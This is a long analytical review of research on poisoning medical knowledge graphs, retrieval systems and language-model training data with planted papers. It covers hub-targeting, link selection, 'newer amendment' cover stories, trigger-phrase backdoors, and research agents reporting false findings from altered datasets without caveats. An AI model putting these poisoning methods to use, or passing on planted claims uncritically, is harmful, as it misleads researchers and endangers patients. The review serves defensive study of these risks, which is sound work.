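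A term's rarity only partly predicts how much its embedding changes between training runs. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) reports that embeddings of rarer words were less stable, but that stability varied widely among words of medium frequency. In *Understanding the Stability of Medical Concept Embeddings*, Lee and Sun (2019) trained embeddings for 25,491 medical concepts three times on the same 348,566 abstracts, with different random starting values. The number of each concept's ten nearest neighbours that stayed the same had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the concept's frequency. "Knee joint operation", with 32 mentions, was as stable as "anaesthesia procedure", with 10,377.

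Lee and Sun trace much of the difference to how varied the surrounding words are. A rare concept that always appears among similar words gets a similar position each time the model is retrained on the same text. This suggests that rare concepts are not all equally unstable, but it doesn't show how far an added paper would move them. The average of two identical results is reproducible, for example, but adding a different third result can still change it a lot. *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* (2020) is a closer test because it added text. Training embeddings on 1 percent more data changed 15 percent of the predictions in a sentence sentiment task. However, the added text was not false, and the result does not separate rare words from common ones.

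### Where the argument fails

A sceptical default can remove most of the difference between small and large literatures. If λ in the regularised average is 100 instead of 1 and the default is 0, one false paper moves the estimate by 0.010 when there are two genuine papers and by 0.003 when there are 200. The estimate from the smaller literature moves about three times as far, compared with 50 times when λ is 1.

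Researchers who look for side effects in databases of patient reports already use a score of this kind. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* explains that such methods pull unstable estimates from sparse data towards no effect. The version in *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* adds 0.5 to both the observed count and the count that chance predicts:

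score = log₂((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5))

In the million-abstract example, this formula cuts the rare disease's score after one false abstract from 6.5 bits to 1.6. The common disease's score hardly changes, at 0.13. The atropine analysis also requires the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval to be above zero. The rare disease would need three false abstracts to pass that test and the common disease eight, so the rare disease would still be slightly easier to poison. The same safeguards would hold back a genuine first report just as much.

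Shared parameters can also limit how far a false link moves a score. In a simple embedding model, each concept has its own list of numbers, and a new link mainly changes the numbers for the two concepts it connects. Other models pass all concepts through a shared network, and the rest of the graph helps determine that network's parameters. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) give this as the reason one planted link affected ConvE, which has a shared network, less than two simpler models.

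*BioBLP* (2023) describes a model that uses one encoder to compute every disease's embedding from a written description. It is meant to improve on models that store a separate list of numbers for each concept, which predict poorly for concepts with few links. A planted link to one obscure disease would have to change the shared encoder, so its effect on that disease would probably be smaller than with separate lists, but it would spread to diseases with similar descriptions. This is an inference, because *BioBLP* compares the models' accuracy, not their resistance to planted links.

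Where a false link sits in the graph can matter more than how many papers support it. Suppose a generator ranks candidates by how many intermediate terms they share with a disease. A false link from the disease to a hub with 9,000 neighbours creates as many as 9,000 new paths, while one to a concept at the edge of the graph might create two. Yang and colleagues inferred from their experiments that a few hub diseases affect large parts of their graph.

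PMI reverses this advantage. The word "blood" appeared in 17.5 percent of Wren's records. If one false abstract linked the rare disease in the example to a term that common, the link would score −0.9 bits, compared with 6.5 bits for a link to the drug with 1,000 abstracts. The common term would open many weak paths, while the drug would open fewer but stronger ones, so which link does more damage depends on how the software ranks those paths.

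In learned embeddings, a false link can change a gene's score for a disease without involving that disease, as with the meaningless links that raised the rank of the gene TRG. In a companion test, Bonner and colleagues deleted links from the highest-ranked new gene for a disease. Deleting links of all kinds lowered its rank, but deleting only its links to diseases had relatively little effect. Counting the papers on a proposed link would therefore miss much of what determines its score.

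### Moving a score and reaching the top

Users see a ranking, and a large change in score may not move a candidate high enough for them to read it. In the PMI example, the rare disease gained 6.5 bits from one false abstract. But any other term with ten abstracts has about a 1 percent chance of sharing an abstract with the drug by accident, which would give it 6.6 bits. If the collection contained 50,000 such terms, about 500 of them would rank just above the planted link.

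Under the regularised average, the number of false papers needed to promote a candidate depends heavily on its starting score. Suppose λ is 1, each false paper has a value of 1 and a candidate needs a score of 0.9 to appear on the first page of results. One candidate has two genuine papers and a score of 0.1, and another has 50 genuine papers and a score of 0.89. The first false paper raises the thinly studied candidate's score by 0.225 and the well-studied one's by only 0.002. Yet it takes 24 false papers to get the thinly studied candidate onto the first page, compared with six for the well-studied one.

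The score needed to reach the first page also varies with the question. For a rare disease, a modest score could be enough, because every candidate may have weak evidence. But when Bonner and colleagues tested software on two diseases with fewer than 30 links each, it ranked many well-connected genes with no recorded link to the disease above genes whose links were in its training data.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues measured how much a narrow lead matters on a graph of general knowledge with about 123,000 entities. For each true statement in their test, they added the one false link they expected to do the most harm. The share of true statements ranked first fell from 37 to 27 percent. Of the 100 that had led by the smallest margins, 49 stayed first. Promoting a false rival usually displaced more true statements than attacking them directly, which the team attributes to the lack of any existing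 evidence about the rival.

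## Planted papers in knowledge graphs

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on how often one false paper puts a drug on the first page of results. It is known as Scorpius, after the software they wrote for it. They built a graph of 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes from 3,818,528 abstracts in Medline, a large index of medical journals. They then added a single false link or a single false abstract, retrained the ranking software and checked where the promoted drug ranked among all the drugs in the graph as a treatment for the target disease. They added the false abstracts only to their own copy of the collection, so the experiment did not test how hard it is to get one into a journal or onto a preprint server.

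### From a false link to a false abstract

In the first test, Yang and colleagues added a link between the promoted drug and its target disease directly to the graph. They used three link-prediction methods, including DistMult, the multiply-and-add score that Sosa and colleagues used for rare diseases. Adding the link raised the share of promoted drugs ranked in the top ten for their target disease from 1.9 to 64.3 percent, and the share ranked first from 0.3 to 48.2 percent.

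About a third of the drugs still missed the top ten, even though the graph now linked them directly to the disease. A strict novelty filter would also have dropped all of these pairs.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether extraction software would turn false text into a link. They made crude fakes by altering real abstracts to link 2,000 unlinked pairs of drugs and diseases. Each of four extraction programs found the intended link in at least 30 percent of the fakes, and in at least 20 percent after random changes to 60 percent of the words.

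Scorpius uses language models to write more convincing abstracts, which need not claim that the drug treats the disease. It searches the part of the graph around the drug and the disease for missing links, estimates with an influence function how much adding each one would help the drug, and favours those that also look plausible. A novelty filter would not catch abstracts like the one it wrote describing pregabalin, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain, as an inhibitor of elastin, a protein in skin and blood vessels.

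One such abstract moved 71.3 percent of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. The figure for directly inserted links was 64.3 percent, but the two probably have different denominators. The wording suggests that the 71.3 percent covers only pairs that already ranked in the top 1,000, or roughly the top 6 percent of all drugs. In a like-for-like comparison, the abstracts did almost as well as adding Scorpius's chosen link directly to the graph, so extraction did little to stop text written to get through it. The drugs rose much less when a strict filter removed suspicious links first.

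Companies already use graphs of this type. Yang and colleagues mention one that Standigm, a drug-discovery company, has used to study idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, but they did not test whether anyone could poison it.

### Well-studied drugs and random diseases

Yang and colleagues chose their targets by pairing each of the 80 drugs that appear most often in Medline with five random diseases. Although the promoted drugs were among the best studied in medicine, a single link or abstract was enough to move most of them a long way. This suggests that obscure subjects are not the only ones that are easy to poison. A large literature on a drug does not protect a drug-disease pair if no paper connects the two.

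The drugs' fame did help them before the attack. If ranks were random, a drug would land in the top ten of 16,468 about 0.06 percent of the time. These drugs ranked that high 1.9 percent of the time, about 30 times as often, as one would expect from software that favours well-connected concepts.

One abstract could have such a large effect partly because of how the graph stores evidence. Each pair of concepts has at most one link, and if sentences disagree about the relation, the software takes a majority vote. A false sentence cannot change the result when 100 genuine ones agree on something else, but if the pair has no link yet, the false sentence alone determines the relation. The resulting link then counts as much as one supported by a thousand abstracts.

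Scorpius added only links that the graph did not already have, so every planted link started with no genuine support. The experiment therefore cannot show how vulnerability changes as the number of papers on a link grows from zero.

Yang and colleagues chose the diseases at random, and the average concept in their graph had only about ten links, so many of the diseases were probably obscure. If so, a typical test pair joined a drug with many links to a disease with few, and much of the movement may have been in the disease's embedding, which had few links to hold it in place. The article reports no separate test of common drugs with common diseases, although most of the new hypotheses described so far involve such pairs. These pairs might be just as easy to promote or much harder.

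### Rare drugs, new drugs and small graphs

Yang and colleagues also made five comparisons to find out what makes a graph easier to poison. The article's text gives the direction of each result but not its size. The last column of the table lists other differences that could have affected the outcome.

| Comparison | Easier to poison | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, medium and common drugs, by mentions in Medline | Rare drugs | Probably the drugs' starting ranks |
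| The same drug with its links and without them | The drug without links, which stood for a new drug | Probably its starting rank |
| A preprint graph and a Medline graph with equal numbers of concepts | The preprint graph | Probably the number of papers per concept |
| The Medline graph at 60,000 concepts and cut down to as few as 20,000 | The smaller graphs | The promoted drugs |
| The Medline graph at 60,000 concepts and enlarged to as many as 120,000 | The original graph | The promoted drugs and the types of concept |

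The comparison of rare and common drugs comes closest to testing the first half of the claim, because the number of Medline mentions directly measures support for a concept. The results agree with the claim. But the comparison measures support for only the drug in each pair, and the article does not describe matching the drugs' starting ranks.

The simulated new drugs give cleaner evidence. Yang and colleagues deleted every link each promoted drug had before carrying out the attack. The drug and the disease stayed the same, but the planted evidence no longer had to compete with genuine links to the drug. These drugs were more vulnerable, as the formula for embeddings predicts. However, the test only compares a drug that has all its usual links with one that has none, so it cannot show how many genuine papers would have given most of the protection.

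Yang and colleagues found that a graph built from preprints was easier to poison than one built from Medline abstracts when the attacker promoted a drug for one disease. This held at all three filter settings they used. The preprint graph covered a single year of bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, and had 15,142 concepts. The team removed concepts from the Medline graph until it was the same size. They attribute the difference to peer review, which they say gives journals better papers. But it may come from the amount of evidence instead of its quality. The Medline graph was built from millions of abstracts, and removing concepts would not have made the literature on the remaining ones as thin as a single year of preprints.

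The test with smaller graphs has a different weakness. Yang and colleagues kept all the drugs and target diseases and removed other concepts, starting with those that had the fewest links. They wanted every attack to start from the same rank, so in each smaller graph they replaced the promoted drug with whichever drug now held that rank. The original drugs were the most common in Medline, so many of the replacements were probably rarer, and rare drugs are easier to promote anyway.

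The enlarged graphs also used replacement drugs, which should have made them easier to poison, but they were harder to poison. This is better evidence that a larger and more varied graph gives some protection. However, even in a graph with 120,000 concepts of ten types, Scorpius raised drugs' ranks considerably when the filter was lenient.

Yang and colleagues left publication dates out of their experiment. They expect emerging topics such as COVID-19 to be more likely targets because more people pay attention to them. This attention gives attackers a motive but doesn't show how easily an attack would work. Research on a new disease would attract many readers but, for a short time, include few papers.

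### Attacks through hubs

An attacker can also look for influential places in the graph instead of thinly studied ones. When Yang and colleagues tried to promote a drug for all diseases at once, they ranked drugs with PageRank, a formula first used for web pages. It gives a concept a high score if other high-scoring concepts link to it:

score of v = (1 − λ)/N + λ × (sum of score of u / number of links out of u)

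N is the number of concepts in the graph, and the sum covers every concept u with a link to v. The setting λ is between 0 and 1, commonly 0.85.

Suppose a disease has 100 times the average score and 99 outgoing links, and an attacker adds a false link from the disease to a drug. The disease now divides its score among 100 links, so the drug gains 0.85 times the average score. A drug with no other incoming links rises from 0.15 times the average to 1, almost seven times its old score. A drug that already has ten times the average score gains only 8.5 percent. These figures ignore the smaller changes the new link causes elsewhere in the graph.

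The most useful disease for an attacker has a high score but few outgoing links to divide it among. Yang and colleagues found that a few diseases, which they call hubs, worked for many of the drugs that gained most. One was leukocytopenia, a shortage of white blood cells. Drugs kept rising until the team had added about ten links, and four of the ten drugs that gained most needed only four links to enter the top ten. Here a false abstract did much worse than a link added by hand, and the team concluded that influencing all diseases with one abstract is much harder than influencing a single disease.

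In PageRank, a concept linked to a hub can gain score from it, and the gain is proportionally larger when the concept is sparse.

The attack in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* also combines the two. The software it targets divides its graph into communities, which are groups of closely connected concepts, and writes a summary of each. The attacker chooses the community with the highest value of

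(1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + L)

D measures how many links the target concept has within the community, and C measures how often the shortest routes between other concepts pass through the target concept. L is the length of the summary. The formula gives a higher score to a central concept in a community with little text, but length has only a modest effect. All else being equal, a 100-word summary scores about 1.5 times as high as a 1,000-word one.

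In this attack, the system gave the attacker's answer 55.8 percent of the time after the attacker rewrote the single best passage, and 91.2 percent after the attacker rewrote three. Choosing passages only by their position in the graph succeeded 65.3 percent of the time, compared with 58.2 percent for choosing them only by relevance to the question. Position therefore mattered, but no test isolated the effect of having less text. The graphs were also tiny, with 104 concepts in the one for *The Little Prince*, compared with nearly 60,000 in the Scorpius graph.

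A second attack in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* made small changes to pronouns and names so that the software no longer linked different mentions of the same concept. Changing 60 of 134,072 words cut the share of correct answers from 95 to 50 percent. Such an attack could split one well-supported concept into several poorly supported ones.

In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani, Sharma and colleagues sorted the links in five standard graphs into ten groups by the plausibility score a link-prediction model gave them. They then corrupted links from one group at a time by replacing a concept or the relation with a random one. They aimed to make predictions worse in general, and corrupting a small share of links did so noticeably in tests on eight models.

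The plausibility score is the model's estimate of how well a link fits the rest of the graph, not of how much evidence supports it, so a link from one paper can score higher than a link from many. Memariani and colleagues' attack is also on a different scale from planting papers. The smallest share of links they altered was 2 percent, which would be 500,000 links in Huang and colleagues' graph of 25 million relations. Someone who can only publish papers could not alter existing links.

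### Graphs that language models read

Much of the work since Scorpius concerns question-answering systems such as GraphRAG and LightRAG. These systems also extract a graph from documents, but a language model then reads the relevant part and writes an answer. They do not rank new hypotheses, although a research agent could use one to search its sources.

Turning documents into a graph can make planted text less effective. In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used medical questions to test an attack designed for ordinary text search. It succeeded 72.2 percent of the time against ordinary search, but only 10.4 and 15.2 percent against GraphRAG's two search modes. They explain that the planted text had few connections to genuine facts, so it ended up in small, isolated communities that ranked low in the search. Their own attack connects the false claim to an established fact and presents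 the claim as a later development. It succeeded 43.3 and 63.2 percent of the time.

These results partly contradict the idea that thinly studied subjects are the easiest to poison, because a false claim with no genuine neighbours may never reach the language model. The lower figure in each pair is for global search, which ranks whole communities. Chen and colleagues attribute its lower success rate to the small amount of planted text compared with genuine text, which is the dilution expected from the arithmetic. On a sparse subject, planted text would therefore be less diluted but would have fewer genuine facts to connect to. This lack of connections may not matter when a user asks about a rare disease by name, because the search then has few other communities to choose from. Chen and colleagues' main experiments could not settle this, since they varied the attack, the planted text and the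 language model but not the amount of genuine text about each question.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, November 2026), a master's thesis, compared attacks on text and on the graph within one LightRAG system. It used UK building regulations, where most questions have a definite answer, such as the minimum width of a staircase. Both attacks planted five passages for each of 150 questions. The text-level passages closely matched the question and gave a wrong value. The graph-level passages added a competing relation to a concept that also appeared elsewhere in the regulations.

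The text-level attack succeeded on 33 questions and the graph-level attack on 22. Before running the experiment, He had predicted the opposite. He could not construct a graph-level attack for seven of the questions, but excluding them only narrows the gap to 31 against 22. The difference was not statistically significant after the thesis's correction for multiple tests, so the evidence that text-level poisoning is more effective is suggestive at best.

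If shared concepts act as hubs, the graph-level attack should do better on questions that contain them. In 60 questions, the attacked concept also appeared in another targeted question. The graph-level attack succeeded on 9 of these and the text-level attack on 11. On the other 83 questions, the graph-level attack succeeded on 13 and the text-level attack on 20. The gap between the two attacks was smaller where concepts were shared, but the numbers are too low to show that sharing was the reason.

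Chen and colleagues found the reverse on LightRAG. In its local search mode, an earlier attack designed for graphs succeeded 49.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 33.1 percent for the attack designed for text. The results may differ because of the cover story in the planted passages. The earlier graph attack presented its false relation as newer than the true one, and He reports that this was the most influential part of the cover story but left it out to make the comparison between text and graph fair.

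He's other results suggest that making a false claim look new is an effective attack. In three further cases, He planted a notice of an invented 2026 amendment. All 18 answers repeated the false value and described it as replacing the original rule, although the genuine text was still in the collection. Established evidence gives little protection if a system accepts that something newer has overturned it. Scientific papers often correct earlier ones, so a generator cannot simply ignore such claims.

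In the thesis, attacks on LightRAG also succeeded more often when more passages were planted. With one text-level passage per question, LightRAG cited the planted passage every time, but the attack succeeded in only 16 percent of answers in one half of the questions and 11 percent in the other. With five passages, it succeeded in 22 and 27 percent, and the planted share of cited sources rose from about 22 to 42 percent. The model was already receiving planted text when there was only one passage, so the gain probably came from the larger planted share. A single false paper would make up a similarly large share of a small literature. But He changed only the number of planted passages and did not compare questions with more or fewer genuine ones.

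The graph can also carry a false claim to the language model without the planted passage. When He blocked every planted passage from reaching the model, 5 of 216 answers to the poisoned questions still gave the false value. He examined two similar cases and found the claim in the descriptions that LightRAG had written for its concepts and links.

In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) added false links directly to graphs that four question-answering systems used. At least one false link turned up in the search results for more than 90 percent of the attacked questions, but the language models sometimes rejected claims that conflicted with what they had learned in training. Models that were better at reasoning over graphs were more sensitive to the false links. The paper compares systems and models, but not subjects with more and less evidence. A model trained on thousands of papers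 about a common disease has something to check a false link against, but it may have almost nothing for a disease with only ten papers.

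## Planted evidence and language models

False material can reach a language model through training or retrieval. Training on a text changes the model's parameters, and deleting the text later does not undo the effect. In retrieval, the model processes a document while working on a question, so the document has an effect only if the search returns it. Generators such as Robin and Co-Scientist rely on both, so a planted paper could shape their hypotheses without appearing in their citations.

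During training, planted text competes with all the genuine text on the same subject. During retrieval, it competes with the other documents the search returns and with what the model already learned about the subject.

### False medical articles in training data

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. They used GPT-3.5 to write 50,000 false medical articles for less than $100, then trained models on data that included some of them. A model with 4 billion parameters produced significantly more harmful medical text when false articles replaced 0.001 percent of its training tokens (words and pieces of words). *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the increase as 4.8 percent. The false text made up roughly a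 million of the model's approximately 105 billion training tokens, equivalent to 1,750 articles of average length. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

The attack worked even on subjects with a large genuine literature, such as vaccines. According to *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a news article about the experiment, The Pile mentions each of the 60 medical topics well over 200,000 times on average. In a separate test on vaccines, when 0.001 percent of the training data was false, more than 7 percent of the model's answers were harmful. When 0.01 percent was false, more than 10 percent were harmful. These rates include errors the model would have made anyway.

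The poisoned models also did worse on topics that the false articles had not targeted. Some of the damage was therefore general, and more genuine papers on a targeted disease might not have prevented it. The 60 topics varied in how often they appear in The Pile, with depression and stroke among the most frequent and the names of particular drugs among the rarest. Comparing the damage on common topics with the damage on rare ones would test the claim about thin evidence more directly than the overall rates can.

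Alber and colleagues were mainly concerned with unmoderated web pages. They classed PubMed, the US government's index of medical papers, as a stable source because the National Library of Medicine oversees it. They put Wikipedia in the same group but warned that vandalism of its less popular articles might escape notice. False papers on obscure subjects could also go unnoticed, because few experts read them.

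### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also built a three-step screen that compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph of 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 relations.

1. GPT-4 breaks the answer into simple statements, each consisting of two concepts and a relation, such as "aspirin treats headache".
2. An embedding model matches the concepts and the relation to their nearest equivalents in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
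3. If the graph contains the matched statement, the screen classes it as true. If not, the screen usually classes it as false.

The screen caught 91.9 percent of harmful passages. Its precision was 80.3 percent, so about a fifth of the passages it flagged were harmless.

The screen would probably wrongly flag a hypothesis generator's best ideas, because a new hypothesis is by definition missing from the graph. It would have the same difficulty with true statements about a rare disease that the graph barely covers. When Alber and colleagues tried a different graph, with few relations other than synonyms, the screen recognised only about 11 percent of true, harmless statements.

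Missing links can also let false statements through. The screen checks a negative statement by looking up its positive version and reversing the result. It correctly accepts "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" because the graph doesn't link aspirin to that condition as a treatment. But if a rare drug causes liver damage and the graph has no record of this, the screen would accept the false statement that it does not. This follows from the screen's design, and the published results don't measure how often it happens.

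The graph itself was built from PubMed papers, so planted papers could end up in the tool meant to catch them. The Scorpius experiment showed that a single false abstract can create a link in this kind of graph.

Alber and colleagues tried three other remedies on poisoned models: instructions to keep to evidence-based medicine, relevant abstracts from a collection of 23 million, and further training on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful output. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, so a modern assistant might make better use of the instructions and the abstracts.

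### Why 250 documents were enough

Alber and colleagues measured poison as a share of the training data. By that measure, larger models should need more of it. They calculated that attacking a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of training documents that are poisoned or on their number. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models more training data, as is usual in practice, but always used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model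 produced gibberish after the trigger but wrote normally without it.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but on none of them with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, less than a twentieth of that share. Halving or doubling the usual amount of clean data for some of the smaller models made little difference. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that getting 250 poisoned documents into a training set through website comments would require posting on 100,000 to a million pages.

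This result is compatible with the idea that genuine evidence dilutes false evidence, even though 20 times as much clean text did not weaken the attack. The trigger was a phrase that ordinary text would hardly ever follow with gibberish, so adding billions of tokens about history or chemistry gave the model almost no new information about what should come after it. Every model got nearly all its evidence on that question from the 250 documents.

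In terms of the regularised average, the number of genuine data points about the trigger stays close to zero however large the training set becomes. A trigger phrase can then be read as an extreme case of a sparse concept, and the result from Souly and colleagues would fit the claim about thin evidence. This is an inference, because they did not vary the amount of genuine text about the trigger.

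The inference suggests that a larger training set would make poisoning harder for common diseases than for rare ones. A larger set probably contains more genuine text about diabetes, so an attacker would need more false articles to have the same effect. It may contain hardly any more about a disease with ten papers, in which case the attacker would need about as many false articles as before. None of these experiments tested this with medical facts.

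In another test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful questions unless a trigger was present. For every poisoned example, the data contained a harmful question without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The refusals did not contradict the poisoned examples, because the trigger determined which behaviour applied, whereas a genuine paper reporting that a drug doesn't work contradicts a false paper reporting that it does.

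In a summary of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effect would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. A similar attack, which made models switch to German, slowly weakened when they continued training the models on clean text alone.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) shows that clean data can help poisoning succeed as well as weaken it. In its experiments, a model learned to answer Michael in German without doing the same for control prompts. One model, Qwen3-8B, hardly learned this from 100,000 poisoned examples alone, doing it at most 4 percent of the time. It also needed clean examples, presumably because it learned when to switch languages from the contrast between the two. Too much clean data weakened the effect again with only 500 poisoned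 examples. With 1,500, the highest rate stayed between 42 and 62 percent even with 400,000 clean examples.

### Genuine text on the same subject

A medical experiment more closely resembles the competition between true and false papers. In *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to damage a small model's knowledge of fever by giving it false examples during fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised dataset. They then tested the model on 183 exam questions that mentioned fever.

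Examples that only paired questions with wrong answers had no clear effect. The model answered 79.8 percent of the fever questions correctly before the attack and between 79.8 and 82.0 percent after 125 such examples. Accuracy fell to 71.6 percent when the examples also gave a faulty explanation for each wrong answer. Xie and colleagues argue that a wrong answer alone affects only one question, whereas a false explanation can change how the model reasons about the subject. A planted paper would normally contain such an explanation.

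In that attack, the 1,300 correct examples in the training data were all about other subjects. Xie and colleagues then replaced some of them with correct examples about fever:

| Correct fever examples among the 1,300 | Accuracy on fever questions after the attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71.6% |
| 50 | 70.5% |
| 100 | 72.7% |
| 150 | 74.3% |
| 200 | 73.8% |
| 400 | 75.4% |

The trend supports the idea that genuine evidence on a subject protects it from poisoning, but 400 correct examples restored less than half of the lost accuracy. The first and last rows differ by only seven of 183 questions, so chance could account for much of the difference.

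Xie and colleagues also found a larger effect that one would not expect from the near-constant-number result. When they doubled the correct examples to 2,600 but kept the poisoned ones at 125, accuracy rose from 71.6 to 78.7 percent, almost back to its starting level. When they doubled the poisoned examples as well, it fell to 72.7 percent. The share of poisoned examples seemed to matter as well as the number. However, they had to use longer explanations in some of the added correct examples, which could have affected the results.

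Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, tested the role of support more directly by altering particular facts in a model's training data and comparing well-covered topics with "long-tail" ones, which appear rarely. The attacks caused 54.6 percent more inaccuracy in the model's recall of long-tail topics. This is the clearest evidence from training that thinly covered subjects are easier to poison. Attacking several facts at once did more damage, particularly on well-covered topics, so a determined attacker might overcome some of the protection that wide coverage gives.

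Causing errors about an obscure subject may be easier than teaching a model a particular false claim about it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe failures on rare knowledge that have persisted as models have grown. *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (2025) reports that models edited to correct medical facts still did worse on rare facts than on popular ones. One reason was that many rare facts have several right answers, as when one drug treats several diseases. If true facts about a rare disease are hard to teach a model, specific false ones may be too. A general rise in errors would not be enough for an attacker who wants a certain drug at the top of a list, because the model would have to learn that drug's name.

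### From a false fact to a false decision

With enough repetition, researchers can overwrite even very well-known facts in a language model. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The models then preferred the false capital on 95.8 to 100 percent of direct tests. These statements may have worked so much better than Xie and colleagues' 125 wrong answers because they all repeated the same few claims, while the wrong answers were about many different questions.

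The false capitals had much less effect on decisions. Tian and Rizoiu had each model answer seven yes-or-no questions about which of eight cities was a country's capital. A fixed rule then chose a city from the answers. Models trained on false statements chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on the same number of true statements.

Yet a correct direct answer did not guarantee a correct decision. In one test of the smallest model, direct answers still favored the true capital over the false one in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one. Further training on true statements restored the direct answers but not the decisions based on them.

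A hypothesis generator also uses what it has learned indirectly, when it connects findings and ranks drugs. Asking its language model whether a planted claim is true could therefore miss or greatly overstate the claim's effect on the ranking. The experiment used only well-known capitals, so it does not show whether false facts about obscure subjects influence decisions more easily.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts had claimed that police arrested more than 180 people for arson. Legal action of various kinds was taken against 183 people, but police charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After training on 100 passages based on the posts, a model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with one of 36 after neutral training. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. The model often failed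 to reproduce the figure of 183 but still repeated the claim about arson arrests, so a check for that number alone would have missed much of the effect.

### What a model has learned and what it reads

The documents a model retrieves may contradict its training or each other. *HealthContradict* calls these disagreements knowledge conflicts and gives the example of a model that has learned one thing about coffee and body weight and then reads sources that contradict one another.

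Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of how such a conflict might turn out:

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence

Suppose a convincing paper multiplies the odds of a claim by 20. If a model's training had led it to give the claim a probability of 1 percent, the paper would raise that to about 17 percent. If the training had favored neither side, the paper would raise the probability from 50 to 95 percent. Three such papers would raise even the 1 percent to about 99 percent if the model treated them as independent. Language models do not carry out this calculation, and the numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows why a planted paper should have more influence on subjects the model has learned little about.

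The search adds to this advantage. Suppose a generator reads the ten most relevant papers on each question. A false paper must outrank nearly all the genuine ones to be read if the subject has 500 of them, but if there are only three, it will probably be read whatever its rank and will make up a quarter of what the model reads. Robin's search found only one paper showing that Y-27632 helps sluggish eye cells clear debris, so a false paper that contradicted it would have been half the evidence on that point.

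This account is consistent with both the rejected links in Zhao and colleagues' tests and the effect of extra planted passages in He's tests, but neither experiment compared well-known subjects with obscure ones.

Knowledge also protects a model only if the model uses it. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that language models wrote medical misinformation on request even when they had the knowledge needed to detect that the request made no sense. Its tests used drugs of varying familiarity from a list of 550 common ones. But the false premise came from the user, and a model may respond differently to one in a retrieved paper.

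### Data voids and an invented disease

A data void is a subject on which a search finds few or no reliable sources. Whoever publishes on it first can supply most of what people and software find. An obscure disease may remain a data void for years, while a new drug may be one only until researchers publish its first trials.

*Nature* reported an extreme case in 2026. Two fake preprints (papers posted online without peer review) described a nonexistent eye condition called bixonimania, and chatbots later repeated claims about it. Because the name was invented, the fakes had no genuine papers about bixonimania to compete with. Similarly, in Souly and colleagues' experiment, a few hundred documents supplied almost everything the model learned about the trigger phrase.

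Bixonimania shows that chatbots can pass on a claim that has no genuine support. It is weaker evidence that they did so because support was missing, since nobody planted a matching pair of preprints about a common eye condition for comparison. Real rare diseases also have at least some genuine papers, and a single good review might be enough for a model to detect a conflict with a planted claim.

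An invented name makes a fake paper hard to contradict but also easy to find. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) point out in *Distributed Denial of Science* that attacks through fake papers rely on distinctive words that make the papers easy to identify. A search for "bixonimania" finds the fake papers at once, but a hypothesis generator starting from a common eye disease would have no reason to search for that word. To affect such a generator, the papers would have to connect the invented condition to something the generator was already looking for.

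### Research agents and altered data

Gyevnár and colleagues tested a less direct attack, which needs no fake papers. An attacker downloads a genuine dataset, changes it to support a false conclusion and uploads it to a public data platform with a misleading description. A research agent may then find the altered version and analyse it for an honest scientist.

The team tested three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each agent investigated five topics, using three prompts per topic that ranged from a single neutral sentence to detailed instructions for a critical analysis. None of the prompts mentioned a dataset. Each topic had two altered datasets, one made to reject a finding and one made to exaggerate it, and only one was available at a time. The team ran each combination five times,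 for a total of 450 runs. They kept the altered datasets in private repositories that looked public to the agents, so no false data reached other users.

The agents downloaded the altered dataset in 84.2 percent of runs. They reported false findings from it without a caveat in 49.56 percent of runs, and with a caveat or some suspicion in another 9.8 percent. They flagged a problem with the data in only 27 runs (6.0 percent), and in 23 of those they attributed it to an error in method rather than deliberate manipulation.

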